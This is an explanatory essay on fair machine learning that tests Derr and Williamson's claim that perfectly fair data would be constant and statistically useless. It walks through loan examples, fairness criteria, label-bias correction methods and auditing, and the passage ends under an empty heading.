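# Whether fair machine learning presupposes perfectly fair data, and why totally random data is statistically useless

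## The question and the terms it needs

Fair machine learning is a field of computer science that tries to keep predictive models from disadvantaging people because of traits such as sex or ethnicity. Banks, employers and courts use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. The models learn from records of past cases, and those records may be unfair if the past decisions were. One family of methods therefore changes the records before a model learns from them. In their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) describe this as training a model on a "repaired" data set.

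The word "repaired" suggests that the data were once in order, or at least that some version of them would be. Favier and Calders state this assumption openly in *How to be Fair?*, a 2024 workshop paper. They start from an ideal world whose data are fair by default, and they treat the data researchers have as a distorted version. In their model, bias either flips some people's recorded outcomes or drops some people from the records. They judge a fairness method by whether it recovers the fair original, which nobody can observe any more.

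Favier and Calders treat the ideal world as a modelling assumption, and its fairness concerns only the groups defined by one sensitive trait. A more ambitious version of the idea supposes that real data are a corrupted version of a dataset free of all group bias, however the groups are chosen. Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, argue that no such dataset exists, or that if one does, nobody could learn anything from it. Their argument is only a few lines long, but it relies on several technical terms, which a small example can introduce.

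### A thousand loans

Suppose that a bank lent money to 1,000 applicants and that 500 of them repaid. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which might be ethnic groups. They also fall into young and old. The bank's records look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| B | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Young | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Old | 500 | 250 | 50% |
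| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

For each applicant, the bank has recorded a 1 (repaid) or a 0 (did not repay). This recorded outcome is the *label*, Y. The *features*, X, are the other recorded facts about a person, which the bank hopes to use to predict the label. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives credit history and income as examples for loans. A model is a rule that turns a person's features into a guess at the label, and that guess is the *prediction*, Ŷ (read "Y-hat").

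In the ideal case, the model predicts 1 if more than half of the people with the same features repay, and 0 otherwise. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that no other rule using the same features makes fewer errors. The rule depends on some pattern that connects features with labels. Income is a very useful feature if high earners repay 80% of the time and low earners 20%, but on its own it doesn't help the bank predict repayment if both groups repay 50% of the time.

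A *sensitive attribute*, S, is a trait that raises a moral concern when people receive unequal treatment because of it. People who share a value of S form a *sensitive group*. The example has two sensitive attributes, one with the values A and B and the other with the values young and old. The bank could leave both out of the features, but the remaining features could still reveal them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that many features, each only slightly correlated with a person's sex, can together reveal it with high accuracy.

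The last column of the table gives each *base rate*, the share of people in a population or group whose label is 1. Here every base rate is 50%, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unusual in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, rates of loan repayment, reoffending and success at work often differ between groups.

### Statistical independence

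Equal base rates are a case of a more general relation. Two events are *statistically independent* when the probability that both happen equals the product of their probabilities:

P(E and F) = P(E) · P(F)

In the loan example, a probability is a share of the 1,000 applicants. The share who belong to group A is 0.4 and the share who repaid is 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. The share who belong to A and repaid is 200 out of 1,000, also 0.2, so repayment and membership of A are independent. Repayment and being young are independent too, because the share who are young is 0.5, and 250 of the 1,000 applicants are young and repaid, which is 0.25, or 0.5 times 0.5.

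Dividing both sides by the share of people in the group turns the equation into a statement about base rates:

P(Y = 1 | S = A) = P(Y = 1)

The upright bar means "among", so the left side is the base rate in group A and the right side is the base rate among everyone. For a label and a group, independence therefore means that the group's base rate equals the overall one. People outside the group then have that base rate too, because the overall rate is an average of the rates inside and outside the group. This is why some authors compare a group with the whole population and others compare one group with another. The two tests always agree when two groups make up the population.

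Now suppose that 240 members of A and 260 members of B had repaid. The bank's total would still be 500, but the share of applicants who belong to A and repaid would be 0.24, while the product would still be 0.2. The base rates would be 60% in A and about 43% in B. Membership of A would now be informative, because a bank that learned an applicant belonged to A could raise its estimate of that person's chance of repaying from 50% to 60%.

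The definition involves only numbers, not causes or mechanisms. Derr and Williamson illustrate this with a die. With an ordinary die, the events "one or two" and "two or three" are dependent, because both happen only on a two, which has probability 1/6, while the product of their probabilities is 1/9. If the die is loaded to land on two half the time and on three the other half, the first event has probability 1/2, the second is certain, and both happen together with probability 1/2, so the same events are independent. Similarly, group A and repayment might be independent among this year's loan applicants and dependent among next year's, though neither the group nor the meaning of repayment has changed.

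### Three criteria for fair predictions

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure whether a model treats groups alike. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), most are equivalent to one of three statements about statistical independence. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Criterion | In symbols | In words | Also known as |
|---|---|---|---|
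| Independence | Ŷ ⊥ S | The model predicts 1 equally often in every group. | Statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Separation | Ŷ ⊥ S \| Y | Among people who repaid, the model predicts 1 equally often in every group, and the same holds among people who did not repay. | Equalized odds |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ S \| Ŷ | Among people with a prediction of 1, equally many in every group repay, and the same holds among people with a prediction of 0. | Conditional use accuracy |

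Derr and Williamson write "Independence" for the fairness criterion and "independence" for the statistical relation. Without the capital letter, the two would be easy to confuse, because all three fairness criteria use the relation.

A model for the thousand loans can meet Independence, Separation and Sufficiency at once. Suppose it predicts repayment for 80% of the people who repaid and, mistakenly, for 20% of those who did not. That makes 160 correct and 40 mistaken predictions of repayment in group A, and 240 correct and 60 mistaken ones in group B. Independence holds because the model predicts repayment for half of each group. Separation holds because the 80% and 20% rates are the same in both groups. Sufficiency holds because, in each group, 80% of the people predicted to repay do so (160 of 200 in A and 240 of 300 in B), as do 20% of those predicted not to repay.

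Independence alone requires much less. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, but accepts the same share of each. If a bank kept its model for group B but picked 200 members of group A by lot, it would still accept half of each group, so Independence would hold. But only about half of the people it accepted from A would repay, compared with 80% of those from B, and both Separation and Sufficiency would fail.

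Unequal base rates cause a different problem, because they bring fairness criteria into conflict. Suppose 240 members of A and 260 members of B repaid, and in both groups the model still predicts repayment for 80% of those who repaid and 20% of those who did not, so that Separation holds. It now predicts repayment for 224 of the 400 people in A (56%) and 276 of the 600 in B (46%), which breaks Independence. Sufficiency also fails, because about 86% of the people with a favourable prediction repay in A and about 75% in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, whenever base rates differ, a model that makes any mistakes cannot have both equal error rates and predictions that are equally reliable for each group. Computer scientists proved this after a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Data with equal base rates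 would remove the conflict, which is one reason to want such data.

All three criteria apply to a model's predictions, but the question about a dataset free of bias concerns the labels the model learns from. Replacing the prediction with the label in Independence gives Y ⊥ S, which means that the base rate is the same in every group. Favier and Calders use this as one of their two definitions of fair data. The loan records satisfy it for A and B, and for young and old.

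### The argument in four premises

Derr and Williamson do not number the steps of their argument. Set out in order, it has four premises:

1. Data are fair to a group when the rate of 1s in the group equals the rate in the whole population.
2. Perfectly fair data are fair to every group.
3. Data fair to every group are constant: all the labels are 1, or all of them are 0.
4. Such data are useless for statistics.

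They conclude that perfectly fair data "does not exist or is statistically useless". Which of these applies depends on whether constant data, such as a column of 1,000 identical labels, counts as a dataset. If it does, perfectly fair data exists but is useless, and otherwise perfectly fair data does not exist.

"Fair" has a purely statistical sense in these premises. Derr and Williamson say that statistical independence is not the same as fairness in general, and they limit their reasoning to the three criteria above. Their definition of fairness to a group applies to any sequence of 0s and 1s. It yields Independence when the sequence consists of predictions, and the condition in premise 1 when it consists of labels.

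"Every group" in premise 2 means any set of people, whether or not anyone has a name for it or a moral interest in it. The loan records are fair to A, to B, to the young and to the old. But 1,000 applicants form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 groups of at least one person, a number with 302 digits, and premise 2 requires an equal base rate in each of them. Derr and Williamson reach this reading through Richard von Mises, an early theorist of probability who defined a random sequence as one whose frequencies stay the same in certain selected parts of it. Data are "totally random" if the frequencies stay the same in every part, and in this sense Derr and Williamson identify perfectly fair data with totally random data. They support premise 3 with a known objection to von Mises, that only trivial sequences, such as endless repetitions of 0 or of 1, could pass so strict a test. They assert premise 4 without argument.

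The argument about fair and random data takes up two short paragraphs near the end of an eighteen-page paper. The paper's main thesis is that fairness and randomness, as machine learning uses the terms, amount to the same thing, so choosing what counts as random is also an ethical choice about which groups to protect. The remarks on perfectly fair data apply that thesis to an assumption the authors see in their field. Discussions there, they write, "sometimes seemingly presume" that perfectly fair data exist, as if fairness methods were needed only where such data are missing. They don't say who presumes this. Their only citation is *Group Fairness* (Räz 2021), which defends Independence against its critics and which they credit with highlighting the presumption.

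Derr and Williamson posted the paper as a preprint on 27 July 2022, presented it that October at a conference on philosophy of science and machine learning in Tübingen, and revised it in November. In the abstract at that stage, they called the equivalence of randomness and fairness a surprising hypothesis. The final version came out online in the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science* on 19 November 2024 and is part of the journal's first issue of 2025. Its abstract ends with a firmer claim, that being fair in machine learning is precisely as hard as defining what it means to be random.

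The four premises are different kinds of claims. One is a definition of what it takes to be fair to a group, and a reader may doubt whether it captures fairness. Another is an interpretation of what other people seem to presume. It takes "perfectly fair" to mean "fair to every group", but they may have presumed something weaker. The claim that such data must be constant is mathematical and can be settled by proof. Whether constant data are useless depends on what one wants from statistics. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, so each needs its own test.

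## What fair machine learning assumes about its data

Premise 2 depends on what people mean when they speak of fair data. Researchers do make assumptions about fair data, but they don't all make the same ones, and some are far weaker than the one Derr and Williamson attack. Four assumptions are easy to run together. Applied to the bank's thousand loans, they are:

| Assumption | What it says about the loans |
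|---|---|
| Clean labels | The recorded 1s and 0s are already fair. |
| Hidden fair labels | Every applicant has a fair label, which may differ from the recorded one. |
| Equal fair rates | The fair labels have the same base rate in group A as in group B. |
| Fairness to every group | The fair labels have the same base rate in all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 groups of applicants. |

Each of the last two assumptions adds a condition to the one above it. The assumption of clean labels is slightly different, because it is that fair labels exist and are already in the bank's records.

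### Clean labels

Most work on fair prediction checks a model by comparing its predictions with the recorded labels. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) point out in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that this can mislead if the labels are already biased. They conclude that anyone who trains a "fair" algorithm on a dataset has assumed, explicitly or not, that the dataset itself is clean.

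Their example is a music school that uses its past admission records to help choose violinists. One can ask whether earlier committees discriminated, and whether this year's committee judges its applicants without bias. If the past decisions are the standard for judging this year's decisions, nobody can answer the second question without first trusting the earlier ones.

Tang and colleagues call data clean when the process that produced them satisfies the practitioner's chosen notion of fairness. Clean labels can therefore have unequal base rates. Suppose again that 60% of group A and 43% of group B repaid. A banker can call these records clean if they see nothing objectionable in that difference, but not if they think fair records must show equal rates.

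Tang and colleagues assume clean labels in order to separate two audits, one of the data and one of what a model does with them, but they don't recommend trusting labels blindly. A model can still treat people unfairly after learning from clean labels. They also note that an algorithm runs the same way whether or not its designer trusts the labels. The assumption shows only in how people interpret their results, which makes it hard to attribute to anyone in particular. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) similarly complain in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* that researchers have mostly proposed and tested fairness criteria as if their training data were unbiased.

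### Hidden fair labels

Someone who distrusts the records can still believe that correct ones exist in principle. The ideal world in *How to be Fair?* is an example. In a second paper, *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, Favier and Calders (2024) call this approach the Fair World Framework. On this view, a model is fair if it would be accurate in the ideal world, whether or not it satisfies any fairness criterion. The fair labels in that world may have different base rates in different groups.

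*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) had earlier based a working method on the belief that hidden fair labels exist. In its model, y_true(x) is the chance that the fair label is 1 for a person with features x, and y_bias(x) is the chance that the recorded label is 1. Researchers see only the recorded labels, but they want to learn y_true.

That is impossible unless something connects the two functions. Jiang and Nachum connect them by imagining a labeller who tries to be accurate but has a bias against certain groups. The fair labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion exactly. The recorded labels miss it by some fixed amount and, among all the labels that miss it by that amount, they are the closest to the fair ones. (Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs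 from another.) The labeller's bias, in other words, does no more damage than it has to. It follows that

y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) · exp(λ · c(x, y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to", λ is a number that reflects the strength of the bias, and c encodes the fairness criterion. If the criterion is Independence, c(x, 0) is 0 for everyone, while c(x, 1) is 1/Z − 1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else, Z being the group's share of the population. With several groups, the exponent contains one such term for each.

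The formula corrects the odds. Suppose the bank's labels came from a loan officer who was biased against the old, rather than from the applicants' payments. There are as many young applicants as old ones, so Z is 0.5, and c(x, 1) is 1 for the old and −1 for the young. So if the bias halves the odds of a 1 for every old applicant, it doubles them for every young one. An old applicant with a fair chance of 80% has fair odds of 4 to 1, which the bias reduces to 2 to 1, or a chance of 67%. A young applicant with a fair chance of 50% also ends up at 67%, so a strong old applicant looks no better in the records than an average young one.

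To undo the bias, Jiang and Nachum change how much each record counts in training. They leave every label as it is, partly because the law might treat altered labels as falsified data. In the example, an old applicant's 1 gets twice the weight of an old applicant's 0, and for young applicants the weights are reversed. Strong old applicants have two 1s in the records for every 0. Weighting makes that ratio four to one, which restores the 80%.

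Training on the biased labels with the right weights is provably equivalent to training on the fair ones, except that some kinds of people count slightly more than others. A flexible enough model trained this way also provably approaches y_true as the data grow. The guarantee is weak in practice, because with ten features, halving the guaranteed limit on the error takes about 17 million times as much data. It takes less if the features vary along fewer than ten dimensions.

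The records don't contain λ, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial. They train a model with equal weights and check whether it predicts 1 as often for the group as for everyone. If it predicts 1 too rarely for the group, they give more weight to the group's 1s and less to its 0s, train the model again, and repeat. This search moves the predictions toward Independence even if the fair labels have unequal base rates, in which case it recovers the wrong labels. When the criterion is Independence, the method therefore works only if hidden fair labels exist and have equal base rates across groups.

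Fair machine learning can assume less about its data when its fairness criterion compares error rates. If a person's features fully determine the fair label, a model that predicted the fair labels perfectly would make no errors in any group. Its predictions would therefore satisfy the criterion whatever the base rate of the fair labels in each group.

Jiang and Nachum tested their weighting method on five standard datasets, ranging from 1,000 German credit records to the Adult dataset, which is used to predict which of 48,842 people earn over $50,000 a year. They compared it with an unconstrained model and two existing methods on four fairness criteria. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 combinations of dataset and criterion. For Independence on the Adult data, it reduced the violation from 0.117 to 0.004 but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a dataset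 about crime in American communities, it reduced the violation from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%.

These error rates are hard to interpret because they count disagreements with the recorded labels. If the model of the biased labeller is right, some of the new "errors" are corrections, but the five datasets provide no way to distinguish corrections from real errors.

For that reason, Jiang and Nachum added a test in which they knew the true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the changed labels identified 88.2% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. The weights brought accuracy back up to 96.2%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. To find the weights, however, the researchers specified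 that 10% of digits should be 2s, which they could do because they had the original labels. A bank can't look up the equivalent figure, which is how many members of group B would repay in a fair world.

### Equal fair rates

Some researchers assume the missing figure. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, consider a university that wants to admit students according to their potential. Nobody can observe potential directly. The university sees grades, which discrimination may have distorted, and only for the students it admitted. The researchers "hold it as self-evident" that potential has the same distribution in every social group, so the true label Y is independent of the social group S. Any decision that depends only on such a label satisfies Independence.

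Their method first learns a summary of each applicant's features that captures as little as possible about the applicant's group. This step uses all applicants, including rejected ones, who have no grades. The method then learns an admission policy from the summaries and updates it as new grades arrive. On artificial data, the policy came close to the best fair one. But the researchers had generated those data using rules that made the true labels independent of S.

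The policy also reduced differences between groups on real data. On the COMPAS records, the unfairness accumulated during learning scored 10.4, compared with 14.6 for a policy trained without any fairness condition, and usefulness measured by the recorded labels rose from 4.6 to 6.2. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that these records contain no true labels, so they cannot say how well the policy performs by the standard they care about. They add that Y may depend on S in some applications, and they advise practitioners to check whether the independence assumption holds in theirs. Practitioners probably cannot check this with data, since Y is assumed to be unobservable. They would have to argue from what the label means and where group differences come from.

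### Fairness to every group

There is little evidence that anyone assumes fairness to every group. Derr and Williamson discuss this assumption under the heading "Fairy Tales of Fairness". The only source they cite for it is page 134 of Räz's *Group Fairness*, and they don't quote from that page. They also added no example between the preprint and the journal version.

Derr and Williamson move from sensitive groups to every group when they interpret the phrase "perfectly fair". They write that such data do "not depend on any (sensitive) group at all", which has two meanings depending on whether the bracketed word is included. Data that don't depend on any *sensitive* group satisfy the assumption of equal fair rates for each sensitive attribute, but independence from every group is a vastly stronger condition. In their formal definition of fairness, Derr and Williamson refer only to a given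 set of sensitive groups.

Some phrases in the field sound as if fair machine learning presupposes perfectly fair data, but they claim less than that. Buyl and De Bie (2022) write in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that "training data devoid of undesirable biases is hard to come by", which could suggest that such data exist somewhere, though the word "undesirable" allows for differences that nobody minds. Favier and Calders describe an ideal world without bias or prejudice, but the mathematics behind this ideal involves only a few groups. Favier and Calders work with two and note that their results extend to any number. Rateike and colleagues also use two, and Jiang and Nachum use between two and eight in their tests on social data.

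These models would also make little sense if the fair labels were fair to every group. Jiang and Nachum want to learn y_true from people's features, which is worth doing only if y_true differs between people with different features. The university in Rateike and colleagues' example hopes to learn something about potential from school grades and similar facts. But high earners are a group, and so are students with good grades. Anyone who expects the fair labels to differ between high and low earners has already rejected fairness to every group, perhaps without considering it. Derr and Williamson therefore have a good reply to loose talk about bias-free data, but researchers who build models on hidden fair labels don't make the assumption that Derr and Williamson refute.

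### Which criteria need true labels

An auditor who only wants to check a model's predictions may not need fair labels. Independence compares predictions across groups, so the auditor can check it without labels. The auditor does need to know which group each person belongs to, and Buyl and De Bie report that people are often reluctant to say. Separation and Sufficiency both involve the label Y, so an auditor who checks them needs labels and has to trust them.

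Buyl and De Bie explain the danger with predictive policing. A system that is supposed to predict crimes may learn from records of arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. Suppose that two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each and that 200 people in each commit a crime. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood, 40% in the other, and no innocent people in either. A model that flags exactly the 400 offenders makes no mistakes, but an auditor who has only the arrest records sees something else:

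| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and arrested | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| Flagged but not arrested | 40 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested | 840 | 920 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 4.8% | 13.0% |

In the arrest records, the perfect model seems to violate Sufficiency, because 80% of the people it flags in one neighbourhood are recorded as offenders and only 40% in the other. It also seems to violate Separation, because it appears to flag innocent people almost three times as often in the lightly patrolled neighbourhood. By the same records, a model that flags only the people police go on to arrest is perfect and satisfies both criteria, but it misses 20% of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 60% in the other.

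Checking Independence gives the right verdict on both models, since the first flags 20% of residents in both neighbourhoods and the second flags 16% in one and 8% in the other. But this works only because offending is equally common in the two neighbourhoods. If it were not, the perfect model would violate Independence. Tang and colleagues criticise the criterion because it can rule out a perfect predictor even when nobody objects to the difference in the true labels. An auditor can check Independence without trusting the labels, but anyone who treats it as a sign that predictions match the fair labels must assume that the fair rates are equal across groups.

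The same problem affects the dispute over COMPAS, whose critics pointed to a higher false positive rate among black defendants than among white ones. Buyl and De Bie argue that without true labels nobody can compute those rates in an unbiased way, so nobody can even measure fairness in this setting. As a general claim about error rates, this would be too pessimistic. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the first model flagged everyone whom the police arrested, so even the bad labels correctly show that it catches 100% of offenders in both places, which satisfies one half of Separation.

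### What wrong labels do to the criteria

Liao and Naghizadeh worked out when a fairness criterion satisfied on faulty data is also satisfied on correct data. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects people based on a score, such as a credit score, and sets one threshold for an advantaged group and another for a disadvantaged group. The firm earns money on each qualified person it accepts and loses money on each unqualified one. It uses the faulty data to choose the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the criterion.

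Besides Independence, they study the two halves of Separation. One requires an equal true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the firm accepts. The other requires an equal false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. For three kinds of error, they found:

| Error in the training data | Independence | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
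| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group appear as unqualified | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group appear as qualified | Survives | Usually fails | Survives |
| The disadvantaged group's scores are misleadingly low | Usually fails | Survives only if the error spares qualified people | Survives only if the error spares unqualified people |

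In the loan example, the model accepts 80% of the 300 people in Group B who repaid and 20% of the 300 who didn't. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list 60 of those who repaid, chosen at random, as not having repaid. The model accepts about 48 of these 60. The records now contain 240 people who repaid, and the model accepts 192 of them, which is still 80%. They also contain 360 people who supposedly did not repay, and the model accepts 60 + 48 = 108 of them, or 30% instead of 20%. The overall acceptance rate stays at 50% because it doesn't depend on the labels.

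A bank that wanted equal false positive rates would conclude from these records that it was too generous to group B, and could raise the threshold for B. This would equalise the recorded rates but make the actual rates unequal, harming the group that was already disadvantaged in the records.

The measured true positive rate stays accurate because the errors are random among the people who repaid, whatever their scores, so the 240 who remain are a representative sample of the original 300. If the errors had mostly hit people with low scores, the 240 would have had better scores than the 300, and the measured rate would have been too high. The errors still do harm. Liao and Naghizadeh show that under all three criteria, wrongly recording qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified raises the thresholds for both groups, so the firm accepts fewer people than it should. When few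 members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, Independence is more sensitive to small errors of this kind than equal true positive rates are.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested these results on American FICO credit scores. They treated the repayment probabilities of white and black borrowers as correct, then lowered those of the black borrowers to imitate bias. Independence and equal true positive rates still held, but the gap in false positive rates grew from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Without any fairness criterion, the firm would have excluded all black borrowers, even at fairly low levels of bias, and each of the criteria prevented this.

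They also flipped labels in the Adult data, with women as the disadvantaged group, and in the German credit data, with people under 30. The results matched the theory with one exception. In the German data, mislabelling unqualified people over 30 should have disrupted equal true positive rates but did not. Such people made up only 15.2% of the dataset, and the true positive rates of both groups were already high, at 0.92 and 0.85, which left little room for change.

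Liao and Naghizadeh had to treat some labels as correct to study the effects of wrong ones. They used the FICO figures as the truth, just as Jiang and Nachum used the original MNIST labels and Rateike and colleagues created their own artificial data. Such experiments can show how a method performs under a known error, but not which errors a real dataset contains, and the advice in the table depends on the error.

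### The bias that common practice takes for granted

Many practitioners choose a fairness measure, look for models that score well on it, and take the most accurate of those. Favier and Calders prove that this procedure involves an assumption about how bias got into the data, even when practitioners never mention a fair world.

They begin with an observation that they call almost tautological. For any fair labels and any recorded labels, some process exists that would turn the one into the other. Hidden fair labels alone therefore exclude nothing. The bank's records are compatible with fair labels under which everyone in group B repaid, and with fair labels under which nobody did. To get any further, one has to assume something about the biasing process, and Favier and Calders collect five assumptions that they find implicit in the literature:

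| Name | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No Harm, No Foul | If a decision improves for one group according to the records, it also improves according to the fair labels. |
| Fairness as Optimization | If a decision improves for one group according to the fair labels, it also improves according to the records. |
| Representation Matters | A decision that fits one group's records less well than it could is not unbiased. |
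| Affirmative Action | The best fair decision comes from applying a separate threshold to each group's recorded probabilities. |
| Double Standard | The best decision according to the records amounts to a separate threshold on each group's fair probabilities. |

The first three assumptions each imply Affirmative Action or Double Standard. These two, in turn, hold only if bias respects the order of people within each group. Under Affirmative Action, if one woman has at least as high a fair probability as another, she also has at least as high a recorded probability. Double Standard requires the same in the opposite direction, from the records to the fair labels. Bias may push all women down relative to men, but it may not reverse the order of two women. Mathematicians call such a process monotonic. (Both assumptions also need a condition on probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%.)

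Favier and Calders give an invented example about who will obtain a PhD. The features are the number of languages a person speaks and whether the person is religious, and all six combinations are equally common. In this example, academia is biased against religious people:

| Languages | Non-religious, fair | Non-religious, recorded | Religious, fair | Religious, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
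| 2 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

If the goal is to select everyone with a fair chance of at least 2%, applying a 2% threshold to the recorded chances wrongly excludes religious people who speak two languages. Thresholds of 2% for non-religious people and 1% for religious people select exactly the right people. This works because the bias did not move religious people who speak one language above those who speak two. If it had, no threshold could have selected religious people who speak two languages without also selecting those who speak one.

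Bias can plausibly change how people of the same sex rank against each other. Favier and Calders imagine a program that screens CVs and favours men. One man writes about himself in the third person and another in the first, so "he" appears throughout one CV and only "I" in the other. The program identifies the first man as male more easily and ranks him higher. The second man loses out through a bias against women, which explains the paper's title. Separate thresholds for men and women would not help him.

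The methods described above share this limitation. When the criterion is Independence and there are two groups, Jiang and Nachum's labeller multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number, which preserves the order within the group. Both label errors that Liao and Naghizadeh studied also preserve the order. We can therefore learn little from their results about bias that treats members of one group unequally.

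Favier and Calders argue that if bias preserves the order within groups, finding the best model only requires finding the best thresholds, and many elaborate methods are superfluous. If bias doesn't preserve that order, they argue, researchers should give up the five assumptions. The methods in use don't fully match either view. Favier and Calders cite experiments by Goethals and colleagues, who found that many fairness methods change the order of people within a group, often for no apparent reason. Some of those methods assume that a model should stay as faithful to the data as possible, which the reordering seems to contradict.

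The proof takes hidden fair labels as given and shows what else people must accept if they believe in them. It does not show that every practitioner believes in them. Tang and colleagues describe an alternative from political philosophy, the *nonideal* approach, which starts from present injustices and asks how to reduce them without first describing a perfectly just world. A bank could take this approach and narrow a gap in its lending because the gap does harm, without assuming that fair data exists, hidden or otherwise, or having a view on what unbiased records would look like.

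### Auditing without the label

Two of the auditing methods in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), can work without true labels. The thesis sets out to correct two simplifications of early fairness research, its reliance on single numbers and its treatment of people as unconnected individuals, but not the assumption that labels are true.

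One audit method is for rankings, such as a list of job applicants, when the auditor cannot see how the system computes its scores. The auditor removes from the ranking whatever the task-relevant features explain and tests whether the remainder depends on the sensitive attribute. The other method examines how much each feature contributed to each prediction. If a second model can predict people's groups from these contributions better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it predicts 1 equally often for both.

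Ferrara also warns about small samples, which affect even a check of Independence. Two groups of 20 people will often differ in their rates by chance. Ferrara therefore replaces fixed limits on the size of a gap with statistical tests that account for group size, and identifies when a group is too small for the data to count as evidence against fairness. Derr and Williamson had listed approximate fairness as a question for later work.

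The older assumptions are still in use. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that refuses loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect past redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. Calling those applicants creditworthy assumes that a correct label exists apart from the one in the records. The audit of rankings also relies on someone's judgement that certain features, such as education, are legitimate grounds for a difference. If past discrimination has distorted those features, the audit will treat part of the unfairness it was meant to find as legitimate.

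## Whether equal outcome rates make data fair

Under Premise 1, labels are fair to a group if the group's base rate equals the overall base rate. This is the Independence criterion with the label in place of the prediction. Separation and Sufficiency, which are also popular criteria, don't yield rival definitions of fair data.

### Why only Independence tells datasets apart

When the label replaces the prediction, Separation and Sufficiency both become Y ⊥ S | Y. This holds for any records, because among people who repaid, the share who repaid is 100% in every group. Independence is therefore the only one of the three criteria that can fail. If a bank recorded that everyone in group A repaid and nobody in group B did, its labels would violate Independence but still satisfy Separation and Sufficiency.

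Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, offer a more exact way to see this. They measure violations of the criteria by mutual information. I(S; Y), for example, is the number of bits by which learning people's groups reduces uncertainty about their labels, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The violation of Sufficiency then splits into three parts:

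I(Y; S | Ŷ) = −I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Y; Ŷ | S) + I(S; Y)

The first part reflects accuracy, or how much the predictions reveal about the labels. The second, "balance", is how much they reveal to someone who already knows each person's group. Hertweck and Räz call the last part "legacy", because it depends only on the state of the world before the model is applied. Premise 1 requires a legacy of zero. If 240 of the 400 people in A and 260 of the 600 in B repaid, the legacy is about 0.019 bits, and no model can change that. But if the predictions match the labels perfectly, the other two parts add up to about −0.019, which cancels the legacy, so Sufficiency holds anyway.

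The argument therefore depends on which criterion defines fair data. If it were Separation or Sufficiency, every dataset would be fair to every group, and perfect fairness would not limit how informative the data could be.

Someone who believes in hidden fair labels can use Separation by treating the recorded labels as predictions of the fair ones and checking whether recording errors are equally common in each group. But this check requires the fair labels. Of the three criteria, only Independence can reveal a fault in a dataset from the records alone.

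### Why one might want equal rates

Räz examines two influential papers' objections to Independence and concludes that the case against it is "rather weak". He calls Separation and Sufficiency "conservative", because a model satisfies them fully when it reproduces the recorded labels. Independence is not conservative in this sense. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) explains that imposing it forces a change in the status quo, since a perfect classifier generally fails it. Critics see this as a defect, but it can also be a reason to want the criterion. If the labels record an unjust state of affairs, a model can copy it and still satisfy a conservative criterion.

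A forced change makes sense only if something is wrong with the status quo. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out what one has to believe to justify such a change. It describes two assumptions, or worldviews, about how observations such as test scores relate to the hidden qualities, such as a student's potential, on which people would ideally base a decision.

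Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", observations are close to the truth, so a group with lower test scores is on average less prepared. Under "we're all equal", all groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter, so a gap in scores must have another cause. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, an American college admission test, which found that its verbal questions work differently for African American students. Someone who thinks the groups are equally able will attribute the gap to the test.

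"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups differ today but decision-makers should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues combine both meanings in one axiom because the mathematics is the same. But the distinction matters for premise 1, because if the groups really are equal, unequal base rates show that some labels are wrong. If we should merely treat the groups as equal, every label may be correct, and equal rates are a goal for decisions rather than a test of whether the records are accurate.

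Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the well-known dispute over whether to treat similar individuals alike or to treat groups alike also really comes from differing worldviews. Either approach can reflect either worldview.

### What each worldview supports

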